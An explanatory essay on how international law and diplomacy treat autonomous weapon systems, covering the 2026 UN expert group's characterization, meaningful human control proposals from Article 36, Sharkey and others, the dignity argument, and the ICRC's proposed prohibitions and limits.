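# Which human controls over weapon systems protect life, and how to specify them

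## Autonomous weapons, the people who use them and the law that binds them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack a target without further human action. Armed forces have owned a few such weapons for decades, mostly guns that shoot down incoming missiles and small aircraft that find and attack radars. Better sensors and image-recognition software now let designers build weapons that search for vehicles or people instead. States have discussed how to respond since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2017, a formal Group of Governmental Experts replaced the initial informal meetings (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The group, which meets in Geneva, adopts its reports by consensus, so a single state can block wording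 it opposes.

The commander and the operator recur in arguments about autonomous weapons. The commander decides whether, where and within what limits to use the weapon. The operator activates it or watches it while it works. In a small unit, the same soldier may do both jobs. Engineers set in advance what the weapon will treat as a target, and they will probably be in another country, not watching, when it finds one.

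### One attack from search to strike

Suppose an army wants to destroy a rocket launcher that has been firing from the woods behind a village, and sends an armed drone to look for it. Before take-off, the commander sets the search area and hours, the kind of target and the number of shots. These first human decisions are use limits, and with some weapons humans have no further input after setting them.

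The drone then searches until its camera picks up a warm, truck-sized object under trees. An operator watching the video can send the drone closer or tell it to move on.

The next step is identification, which means deciding what the object is. A person might judge a lorry to be a launcher or a farm vehicle loaded with pipes. An autonomous weapon compares its sensor data with a target profile, the pattern of data that makes it treat something as a target. People wrote that profile, perhaps months earlier, without having seen this particular lorry.

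Selecting a target is a separate step from identifying it, though software can combine the two. A truck may be a launcher and still be the wrong thing to hit now, because children are walking past it or its crew has climbed out with their hands up. A person who selects the target can check for bystanders and surrender.

A person may then approve the strike. If the weapon instead completes the sequence alone, the commander has in effect approved in advance a strike on any object that fits the target profile within the limits.

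A missile may fly for half a minute before it strikes. During that time, the operator can still steer it into an empty field if the radio link holds and the missile accepts new commands. Cancelling or redirecting an attack after activation is called an override. Some weapons also have self-deactivation, a built-in mechanism that makes them harmless after a set time or event.

The last step is assessment, which means finding out what the missile hit and who is hurt. An engagement is one use of force by one weapon against one target. For a weapon that can carry out several engagements, assessing one is the best chance to prevent a mistake in the next.

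So people act in every attack, even those by the most autonomous weapons. The dispute is over whether a decision at an early step, such as drawing the search area, can replace a decision at a later one, such as looking at the truck.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human role by calling this sequence a loop. A person is in the loop when each engagement needs that person's approval, as with the American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone. A pilot and a sensor operator watch its video from a ground station, often thousands of kilometres away. The aircraft can do much of its own flying, but it releases a missile only when the crew acts. If the missile is laser-guided, the crew can still move the laser off the target after launch.

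A person is on the loop when the weapon attacks by itself but the person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry as their last defence against missiles, searches for targets, tracks them, assesses threats and fires by itself in its automatic mode. It works this way because a crew that had to approve each burst might do so too late. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers three kilometres in about ten seconds. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes features that make such defensive weapons easier to control. The user is beside the weapon, knows the surroundings and can switch it off when they change. The target profile is also fixed and simple (munitions in the sky), so the operator has a fair idea of what will set the weapon off.

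People are out of the loop when no one can act after the weapon is activated. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition. This is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. The crew launches the Harpy towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars, and it searches for radar signals that match its target profile and attacks the source. The crew does not know in advance which radar it will strike, when it will strike, or whether it will find one.

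These labels describe a way of using a weapon more than the weapon itself. The Phalanx can also require a human order before firing. An on-the-loop drone becomes an out-of-the-loop drone when the enemy jams its radio link. The labels also don't measure how carefully the operator decides. An operator who approves a strike after looking at a box on a screen for two seconds is as much in the loop as one who has studied the target house for a week.

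### What the UN text covers

On 4 September 2026, after three years of drafting, the Geneva expert group agreed on how to characterize a "lethal autonomous weapon system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, gives the wording from paragraph 25 of the group's report. Such a system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

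The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood in December 2025, includes all three functions, identifying, selecting and engaging. The wording of November 2024 had "identify and/or select", and by September 2025 the draft mentioned only selecting and engaging. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists the word "identify" among the most debated issues of the September session. The choice matters because a weapon falls outside the text if a person performs any one of the listed functions. France's delegate made this point in the debate of 31 August 2026, saying that where a human does the targeting, the general law of war applies and the characterization does not.

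States argued over the phrase "is capable of" throughout the final week. China wanted the text to cover systems "designed to" kill people, and India also preferred "designed to" but did not insist on it. China feared that a broader text would cover ordinary missiles and other long-established weapons, while India feared it would cover civilian technology with military uses. Switzerland replied, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that "designed to" would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. The next day, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Israel defended compromise wording about components that operate together "to identify, select, and engage", while Germany, Japan, Norway and Canada backed a British proposal to keep the word "can".

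The Swiss objection seems right for a rule about control. A manufacturer can describe a drone as needing human approval for each shot but build in a setting that lets it fire without approval. A test of purpose would allow that drone because of how the manufacturer described it.

Before the group adopted the paragraph, its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the understanding on which it had proceeded. According to the United Nations transcript, which is unofficial and was produced by speech-recognition software, he said that "is capable of" governs everything that follows it, including the manner of engagement. He said that a system's design purpose and primary function do not matter, and that the group had considered proposals based on them but not adopted them: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." This also resolves much of a dispute over lethality,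 in which Russia had insisted that the text mention causing death and Belgium had worried that such words would exclude less-than-lethal weapons. On the Chair's reading, a weapon that can kill is covered even when it is used only to destroy an empty lorry.

However, the broad wording may cover too much. Sari points out that in a military network one sensor may spot a target, a second system may check it and a third may fire, in combinations that change from hour to hour. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that a weapon could do without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The Chair thought that "operating together" meant the same, but Sari doubts it and suggests that states might now have to put equipment that is not a weapon through the legal review that treaty law requires for new weapons. The burden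 is small for now because paragraph 25 by itself forbids nothing, but it could be larger in a binding treaty.

The wording on specific targets may matter more for human control. A system falls outside the characterization when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target" or "specific group of targets". Pakistan's delegate warned that soldiers usually identify groups by their characteristics. If "tanks" counted as a specific group, the text would not cover a weapon that roamed for days choosing which tanks to attack, the very kind of weapon that prompted the talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) shared the concern. ICRC (2026), a working paper for the session, had called the draft paragraph workable and warned against any narrowing. Norway suggested that one vehicle with a known licence plate, or a particular convoy moving down a particular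 road, should count as specific.

The Chair's statement settled the matter much as Pakistan had hoped. A specific group is one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A system that picks its own targets within a category still falls under the characterization. The characterization therefore covers the Harpy, but not a missile that a crew has aimed at one chosen bridge.

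Brazil raised a harder case, in which a munition is aimed at one specific target but searches for it for hours or days while the target's surroundings change. It wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. Israel answered that a person who has chosen the target has already made the critical judgement. Singapore observed that people can only anticipate the circumstances of a future attack, not determine them. The Chair's closing explanation covered groups but not the timing of an engagement.

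Pakistan called the paragraph a characterization of the subject of the talks, not a definition. One of its sub-paragraphs lets later negotiators add or exclude types of weapon. They may want to exclude the Phalanx, since the wording covers a gun that can bring down a crewed aircraft. Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded its view that the paragraph is descriptive and that the whole set of elements creates no new obligations.

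### Software that only recommends

Much military AI does not fire weapons. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a vision system that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them. Other programs analyze intelligence and propose targets, which some people approve and others strike. Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded from an earlier draft that the UN characterization would not cover such decision-support systems. The adopted wording gives no reason to think otherwise, since the software does not engage targets and a person intervenes before any strike.

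But suppose a program has labelled the truck under the trees a launcher, and the officer who approves the strike has seen only that label. The machine has then identified and selected the target, and the human has merely signed off. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can reduce approval to a formality, so the question of control is the same whether or not a system falls within the UN characterization. SIPRI's researchers see the case for widening the talks to such software, but warn that this could reopen the characterization and force the group to start again. That diplomatic risk does not make the officer's approval a better check.

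### What the law requires, and for whom

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs attacks with any weapon. Its rules bind states and people. As the British delegate told the group, "It is not the system that exercises legal agency, it is the human." Most of the argument about autonomy concerns three of the rules.

Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. It protects other civilians, as well as soldiers who are out of the fight because they are wounded, sick, captured or surrendering. These soldiers are hard for a machine to identify. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands becomes unlawful to attack within a second or so, but a target profile built on uniform, body heat and position would still match because none of those features has changed.

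Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. It protects civilians near a lawful target but accepts some of their deaths. Harm to enemy soldiers who are still fighting does not count, and lawyers disagree about whether harm to wounded soldiers does. The comparison can change with the circumstances, so a strike on a launcher next to a school may be proportionate at night but not when the pupils are leaving.

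The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive. The rule mainly protects civilians, but verification also protects hospitals and ambulances, and the wounded soldiers in them. The duty to verify applies when the target is identified, and the duty to cancel applies at the strike. A weapon that no one can recall is not unlawful for that reason alone, but compliance depends more on what people knew and decided before they launched it.

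### Three meanings of preserving life

Nearly everyone in this dispute wants to preserve life, but they mean different things by it. Some mean fewer civilian deaths, while others mean fewer deaths overall, including soldiers on both sides. Still others mean that no machine should decide to kill a human being, regardless of how many people die.

An autonomous weapon can meet one of these concerns and fail another. A very accurate one might spare the whole village and kill thirty conscripts who would have surrendered to a patrol. Another might make fewer mistakes than tired soldiers and still violate the principle that a person should make the decision. Russia, at a September 2026 meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, argued that such weapons have big advantages in reducing harm. The UN Secretary-General calls them "morally repugnant".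 The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, states its principle in the title and calls for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Accuracy figures could in principle show whether Russia is right, but they could not settle whether the ICRC's principle is right, so the two sides are often arguing about different questions.

Advocates of the main positions weigh the three differently. Those who want a person to judge each attack rely most on the objection to killing by machine decision. Supporters of fixed limits and human supervision care mainly about civilians, though many also raise that objection when the target is a person. Those who would leave the form of control to commanders weigh civilian harm against military need, as IHL does. Those who favour more autonomy base their case on the number of people killed, mainly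 civilians but sometimes soldiers too.

### What a rule can specify

"Human control" is too vague a phrase to test a weapon against, but a rule can break it into four requirements. The first, information, covers what the commander and operator must know about the target, its surroundings and the weapon. INHR, a non-governmental group that runs expert dialogues on military AI, told the Geneva meeting that the power to intervene is not enough if the person cannot understand the system. The second, timing, covers how close to the strike the human decision must come and how long the person must have to make it, and Brazil and Israel disagreed on this. The third is an override, and the rule can specify how late in the attack it must still work and what the weapon must do if the link fails. The fourth, supervision, covers how many weapons one person may watch at once and who is accountable when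 one of them hits the farm lorry.

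## The view that a person must judge each attack

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of an argument over British policy. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had issued a doctrine note about an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports each find to a supervisor. According to the note, letting such an aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and would be "entirely legal" if the system assessed distinction and proportionality properly.

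In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, argued that this left the promise close to meaningless. Someone always sets a few parameters before a weapon goes out, so a minister could claim human control over any weapon. Article 36 asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed three requirements. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has come up as a target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must answer for the result.

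*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36 released its own paper on 23 April 2013, the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London, according to its announcement, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks at the CCW's first meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*.

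Critics complained that "meaningful" was vague. Article 36 (2016) replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "necessary" would be just as vague until states agreed what control consists of. The group had a reason to avoid "appropriate", though, because that word makes the standard depend on the context. The UN drafts now use "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than Article 36's preferred wording.

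### What control consists of

The fullest early account is *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), by Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner. They begin by saying that they expect most people to agree that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding why, is not in control either. They then name four things that a controlled weapon needs.

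The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Reliability includes failing safely, so a drone with an iced-up camera should fly home rather than shoot at blurred shapes. Transparency means the operator can find out which goals and reasoning led the system to act, through an interface designed for real users rather than ideal ones in a laboratory. Predictability depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. Article 36 notes that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small patch of land. But in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer search always means less control, because people come and go and the commander's aims may change.

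The user must have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. For the rocket launcher behind the village, the commander should know which outcomes to achieve and which to avoid, what else matches the target profile, how far the fragments fly and who is in the woods that morning.

Human action must be timely, meaning that a person starts the attack while the information behind it is still accurate. Roff and Moyes also want a capacity for timely intervention after the attack starts, but they interpret this broadly. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention can come from "another system, process, or human". No person can act within a picosecond, so an automatic cut-off must sometimes count. A munition that disarms itself after ten minutes might therefore meet the requirement, even though no one can call it back.

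There must also be accountability. Identifiable people must know beforehand that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do, and the organisations that produced the system must answer for their part. (Whether courts could in practice hold anyone responsible is a separate problem.)

Roff and Moyes do not say how much of each element is enough, which they regard as a political choice. Their list is therefore more a set of questions than a standard that a weapon could fail. But they set one firm rule, that a weapon may not move from one attack to another unless a human orders it to and makes a legal judgement about the new attack. A general's approval of a whole campaign does not satisfy this rule, because the judgement must be made at the tactical level, where someone can know the particular place and time.

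A year earlier, the American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had proposed a shorter list in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They require that operators make informed, conscious decisions, that operators have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, and that designers test the weapon and armed forces train its operators so that control is effective. They also worry about empty approval, and imagine a person who presses a button each time a light bulb comes on. But they do not require that anyone be able to stop the weapon after launch.

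Horowitz and Scharre left this out because they started from the weapons that armed forces already use. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that fire by themselves under human supervision, and the two think states will reject any definition that outlaws weapons hardly anyone objects to. They criticize the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that in 2014 demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" and a means of rapidly aborting any attack. They argue that fighters have lacked full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be called back.

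They are right about full awareness, and Article 36's word "adequate" is the better standard. The rock is a less persuasive precedent because it lands in a second or two, while a loitering munition can circle for hours, and a school bus may park beside the target in that time. The case for being able to cancel an attack gets stronger as the time between the decision and the strike increases.

### Sharkey's five levels

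Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who chaired ICRAC, asked what kind of thinking each form of control allows. He presented the scale below, which has five levels of human control, at an ICRC expert meeting reported in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014). He judged it more strictly in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018).

| Level | Who does what | Verdict in 2014 | Verdict in 2018 |
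|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Acceptable in suitable conditions | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable in suitable conditions | Could be acceptable if the person deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Could be acceptable with enough time | Unacceptable |
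| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The verdicts rest on a distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Stress and hurry disrupt slow thinking. When people think fast, they resolve ambiguity without noticing it and build a story from whatever is in view. In one of Sharkey's examples, people loading muckrakes onto a truck look like people loading rifles. In another, a man firing a gun looks hostile to anyone who hasn't seen the wolf hunting his goats. Fast thinking is also prone to automation bias.

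A short time to veto leaves room only for fast thinking. It also changes what happens if the person does nothing. When a strike needs approval, an operator who is unsure can simply wait, and no one dies. When a strike needs a veto, the same hesitation lets it go ahead. IHL presumes that a person of doubtful status is a civilian, and Sharkey objects that a veto system undermines this presumption. As an example of what rushed vetoes can do, Sharkey cites the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen. (This happened in 2003, not in 2004 as Sharkey writes.)

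In 2014, Sharkey considered approval acceptable if the person had time to deliberate. The stricter 2018 verdict cites an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who were asked only to approve the computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

The earlier verdict seems more convincing. A list with one entry is a single recommendation, and Sharkey warns that people tend to accept the top entry of a ranked list. If time and attention can make a list safe, they should also make a single recommendation safe. The experiment does show that human approval alone is not a safeguard. How often operators catch a wrong target depends largely on what they can see and check.

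Sharkey also allowed an exception in 2014 for guns such as the Phalanx, which "may be acceptable" against military objects if a human is constantly watching. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) turn such exceptions into if-then rules, in which the level of control required depends on the mission, the place and the task.

### The argument from dignity

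Sharkey's case depends on how people and machines perform, so better machines could weaken it. They could also weaken an early argument in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter because it could not understand human intentions. The moral argument is meant to hold however good the software becomes. Asaro's *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) separates whether a machine could make acceptable decisions about killing from whether it ought to make them at all. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes the same argument in terms of human dignity, and holds that the objection would remain even if the weapons made no errors. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch helped to found, also opposes letting machines reduce people to data.

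The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision to kill respects human dignity only if whoever makes it grasps what a life is worth and what its loss means.
2. A machine cannot grasp this, because it is not alive, cannot suffer and handles people as data.
3. When an autonomous weapon attacks a person, the machine makes the decision to kill.
4. Therefore, letting an autonomous weapon attack a person violates human dignity, and no one should do it.

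The claim that machines do not understand what death is is hard to dispute for present weapons, such as those with software that matches heat and shape to a target profile.

One reply is that missiles and mines do not grasp it either. A missile aimed at a chosen target is a weak counterexample, because a person has made the decision to attack. A mine is a better one, because it kills whoever steps on it without anyone having made a decision about that person. Asaro admits that mines, certain guided missiles and some automatic defences are precursors of autonomous weapons. An advocate of the view can consistently answer that mines are wrong too. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, though mainly because they go on maiming civilians after wars end.

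The mine does show a weakness in the argument, because hardly anyone would say that a mine *decides* to kill. Article 36 is on the same side as Asaro but insists that machines never apply the law and only run a process that the commander has anticipated. If so, the commander decides, perhaps badly, and the third premise is false.

Proponents can repair the argument by dropping the claim that the machine decides. They would then object that no person considered the lives at stake in the circumstances in which the weapon took them. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, came close to this in 2013 when he wrote, in a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, that a human being must decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. This is a strong objection to a weapon that roams for days looking for soldiers, but a much weaker one to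 a weapon that a commander releases over a known enemy trench for five minutes. That is not very different from shelling the trench, since gunners do not know the people they kill either.

Another reply is that soldiers under fire may have little time to deliberate. Horowitz and Scharre point out that troops who storm a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant, and a fighter pilot may have a few seconds to decide whether to shoot. If killing requires deliberation, much ordinary combat does not meet that requirement. Asaro answers that the allowances we make for people under duress should not become the standard for designing weapons. If rushing operators makes them do no better than a machine, that is a reason to stop rushing them. Heyns asked for a moment of deliberation only "in those cases where it may be feasible".

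Those answers are fair, but they leave a problem. If a soldier's split-second shot is acceptable because the soldier understands death, the commander who launched the autonomous weapon meets that condition too. A better explanation seems to be that the soldier can see the other person and hold fire if that person surrenders. In that case, what matters is what the attacker knows and when, and a rule could require both without mentioning dignity.

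In support of this view, Human Rights Watch also cites a retired US Army Ranger who studied killing in war and found that most people intensely resist it. This resistance can save people whom the law would allow soldiers to kill, such as a sleeping sentry, and no target profile contains it. It is unclear how much of it remains in an operator who sees only a label on a screen.

The dignity argument is therefore strongest against weapons that target people, and it supports the separate proposal to ban them. It gives little reason to have a person judge each shot at an incoming missile or an unattended radar.

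### Each attack or each target

People who hold this view often use "each attack" and "each target" interchangeably, but in IHL one attack can include several engagements. Suppose four launchers are in the woods behind the village. Asaro wants an informed human decision "in each and every use of force", so a person would have to consider four strikes. Sharkey's ideal level also has a person deliberate about a target before any attack begins.

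Article 36 asks for human judgement over each attack, and accepts that one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects. One judgement could then cover all four launchers, if they formed a single military objective and the commander knew the woods well enough. The drone would be an autonomous weapon, because it would find and strike each launcher by itself, but this use of it would satisfy the requirement. If it then flew to another valley and found a fifth launcher, it would have to wait for a new human decision.

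The legal case for this version rests on Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the main rules on attacks. Its rule on precautions addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must be people. An attack must be directed at a specific military objective whose destruction offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The group Article 36 concludes that a person must judge each objective at the time of the attack, and that a machine which picks a new objective has gone beyond any judgement a person has made. This conclusion does not depend on how well the software works, which is its main advantage over arguments about error. But it is an inference from the treaty. In 2013 Article 36 acknowledged that the existing rules do not explicitly require meaningful human control over every attack, which is why it wanted a new treaty.

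A practical argument also supports this view. Horowitz and Scharre note that a faulty autonomous weapon could, in theory, strike many wrong targets. If a person has to judge each attack afresh, and knows what the previous attack hit, the fault may destroy one farm lorry instead of twenty.

How much protection this gives depends on how large an attack can be, which the law does not settle. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that strikes the individual vehicles of a group. One judgement might reasonably cover all the vehicles if they are in a bounded area that the commander knows. As they spread out, the commander knows less about what is around each of them. At some point one judgement can no longer cover them all, but no one has said where that point is. The Geneva experts met the same difficulty when they discussed what counts as a "specific group of targets".

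Article 36 worries that autonomy itself will stretch the concept of an attack. If a commander may call a week-long search of a province "an attack", then approving the search would meet the requirement that a person judge each attack, and the requirement would achieve nothing. Legal reviews of new weapons might not catch this, because the weapon would change the meaning of the test that reviewers apply to it.

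Requiring a person to judge each target avoids the problem, since counting targets is much easier than saying where an attack ends. But this rule would forbid the Phalanx's automatic mode unless it made an exception, and it could produce hundreds of the hurried approvals that Sharkey warns about. Requiring a person to judge each attack is more workable, but only if the rule also limits the area, duration and number of engagements that one judgement can cover.

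### What campaigners asked for in 2026

In its recent documents, the Stop Killer Robots campaign does not ask for a person to approve every target. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) called on states to use the CCW's Review Conference in November to launch negotiations on a treaty, and to finish them within a year. By the campaign's count, 130 countries supported a binding instrument and more than 70 were ready to negotiate from the Geneva group's text. The campaign thought the text could supply the main rules on meaningful human control, but objected that it did not address weapons that target people. It also feared that the growing focus on compliance with existing law would draw attention away from human control.

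Early in 2026, Human Rights Watch asked the Geneva group to prohibit systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. It was willing to accept the term "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead, because it cared more about the prohibition than the wording. It also wanted the group to restore a deleted passage requiring that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use. These are largely the qualities Roff and Moyes listed ten years earlier.

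Stop Killer Robots told the group on 4 March that an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects in its context of use is a key component of control, and that automation bias is a threat to it (*Box IV*, 2026). The campaign argued that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and that many of the more complex ones could not be under meaningful human control.

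Human Rights Watch proposes regulations for the autonomous weapons that a treaty would still allow. These could require operators to understand how the system works and be able to intervene, and could limit the weapon's targets, area and time of operation. A weapon that met all of these conditions could still strike a launcher that no person had looked at.

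## The view that weapons need fixed limits and human supervision

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and most states would accept a weapon that strikes a launcher no person has looked at, as long as people have decided beforehand what it may search for, where and for how long. They want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that raised this approach (Perrin, 2025, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

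Supporters of the approach disagree about which weapons to prohibit, so the vote overstates their agreement. The UN drafts prohibit weapons that no one could use lawfully, which existing law already rules out. The ICRC would also prohibit weapons that target people, however well the weapons work.

### Three kinds of control

Much of the practical thinking behind this view comes from *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a study by Vincent Boulanin, Neil Davison and colleagues for SIPRI and the ICRC. It starts from the problem that whoever activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what, when or where it will strike. The study sorts measures that can reduce or compensate for this uncertainty into three kinds.

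Controls on a weapon's parameters restrict what it may do. The commander who sends a drone after the rocket launcher behind the village could restrict it to attacking launchers, limit its search to forty minutes within an area of woodland four kilometres across, and allow it one shot. The commander could also have it disarm itself if it finds no target.

Controls on the environment restrict who and what is near the weapon. A navy might use an autonomous weapon only in waters far from shipping lanes. On land, the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines requires armies to mark, fence and guard the fields where they lay long-lived anti-personnel mines. Fewer civilians can step on a mine behind a fence, although the mine still cannot distinguish them from soldiers.

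Controls through human-machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene. For example, a crew member watches a Phalanx gun in automatic mode and switches it off when a friendly helicopter approaches.

Combining the three kinds of control makes sense because they fail in different circumstances. A time limit stored in the weapon still works when jamming cuts off the supervisor. A supervisor can respond when the school next to the launcher lets its pupils out early, which a time limit can't do. A fence protects people even if the software and the supervisor both make mistakes, but an army can rarely fence off a battlefield, and civilians who have left an area tend to come back for their animals or relatives. Boulanin and colleagues therefore don't prescribe one mix for all weapons. Their advice is sensible for a commander but harder to turn into a treaty, because a state can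 describe almost any arrangement as the right mix for the circumstances.

### The ICRC's two prohibitions

The ICRC's own policy, published in May 2021, would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. If a drone keeps learning during flight and revises its model of what a launcher looks like, the commander who approved the original target profile no longer knows what the drone will attack. Even a much simpler weapon, such as a munition that homes in on hot engines, may be predictable over empty desert but unpredictable over a town, so the prohibition has to cover how weapons are used as well as how they are designed.

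Every weapon is unpredictable to a degree. Gunners can't say where a particular shell will land, but they have tables that show how far shells scatter, and they can work out who lives within that distance. The commander of an autonomous weapon needs similar knowledge about which objects the weapon will mistake for targets, and that depends on what is in the woods that day. The ICRC's word "sufficiently" leaves open how good this knowledge has to be.

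The other prohibition covers weapons that target people. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes barring states from developing or using an autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or one whose target profile otherwise represents people. The first part closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans those mines. The second part covers weapons that the treaty's drafters did not have to consider, such as a drone that recognises soldiers from a distance.

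The working paper gives three reasons, and the main one is legal. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations against civilians or against wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. A weapon that can't recognise surrender may also in effect deny quarter, which means leaving no survivors. The second reason is that police forces could acquire the weapons. Human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a target profile can't establish that either condition is met. The third is that armed groups and criminals could get hold of the weapons or modify them.

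The legal reason is strong for present technology, but it is a claim about risk, so a weapon that reliably recognised raised hands would weaken it. The other two reasons would still hold. A cheap weapon that was better at finding particular people would be more attractive to a criminal or a repressive police force.

The prohibition also has an odd boundary, because a weapon whose target profile represents tanks would remain lawful under the ICRC's wording even though it kills the three or four people usually inside. If the objection is that a machine should not decide who dies, the crew have as much claim to protection as soldiers on foot. The distinction makes more sense as a way to reduce mistakes, since a tank is easier to recognise than a combatant and remains a military objective when its driver puts down a rifle. But a crew that has decided to surrender is still in danger until it has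 climbed out and moved well away.

### Military objects and the bus

The ICRC would limit the targets of the remaining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The phrase comes from the legal definition of a military objective, under which an object can qualify by its nature, location, purpose or use if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A warship qualifies by nature, while a hill that overlooks a road may qualify by location. Purpose means intended future use, so a hotel qualifies by purpose when an army is about to turn it into a headquarters, and by use once the army has moved in.

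The working paper explains the restriction with the example of a civilian bus. An army borrows the bus to carry soldiers, which makes it a military objective by use. The soldiers then get off and the bus returns to civilian service. If an autonomous weapon was set to target the bus while it carried soldiers, it may strike when the bus is full of civilians. The people who set the target were right at the time, but their information went out of date and the weapon had no way to detect the change.

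A missile, tank, military radar or warship is much less likely to change in this way, so the delay between the human decision and the strike does less harm. The restriction makes up for some of the control that people lose when a weapon determines the moment of attack. It doesn't require anyone to watch the weapon, so it is useful where radio links are poor.

The restriction doesn't prevent errors of recognition, however. A launcher is military by nature, but a weapon may mistake a farm lorry loaded with pipes for one. The restriction would also leave an army little use for autonomous weapons against insurgents, who often fight from pickup trucks and ordinary houses, which are military only by use. The ICRC would probably regard that as a benefit, since civilian and military objects are hardest to tell apart in these wars.

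### The UN text on human control, clause by clause

The Geneva expert group's drafts put parts of this view into clauses. The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 gives the principle in paragraph 6 of its third part, Box III: context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. Paragraph 7 lists five measures, A to E, through which states "should" ensure it. The clauses quoted below are from this draft.

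Clause A calls for states to operate the weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control", in which a human assesses the legal obligations, especially as they bear on the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. For the launcher, this means that an officer must consider whether the attack is lawful and can't leave the question to software. The clause doesn't specify when, so an assessment made the night before would seem to meet it. Clause A also calls for "due regard for ethical considerations".

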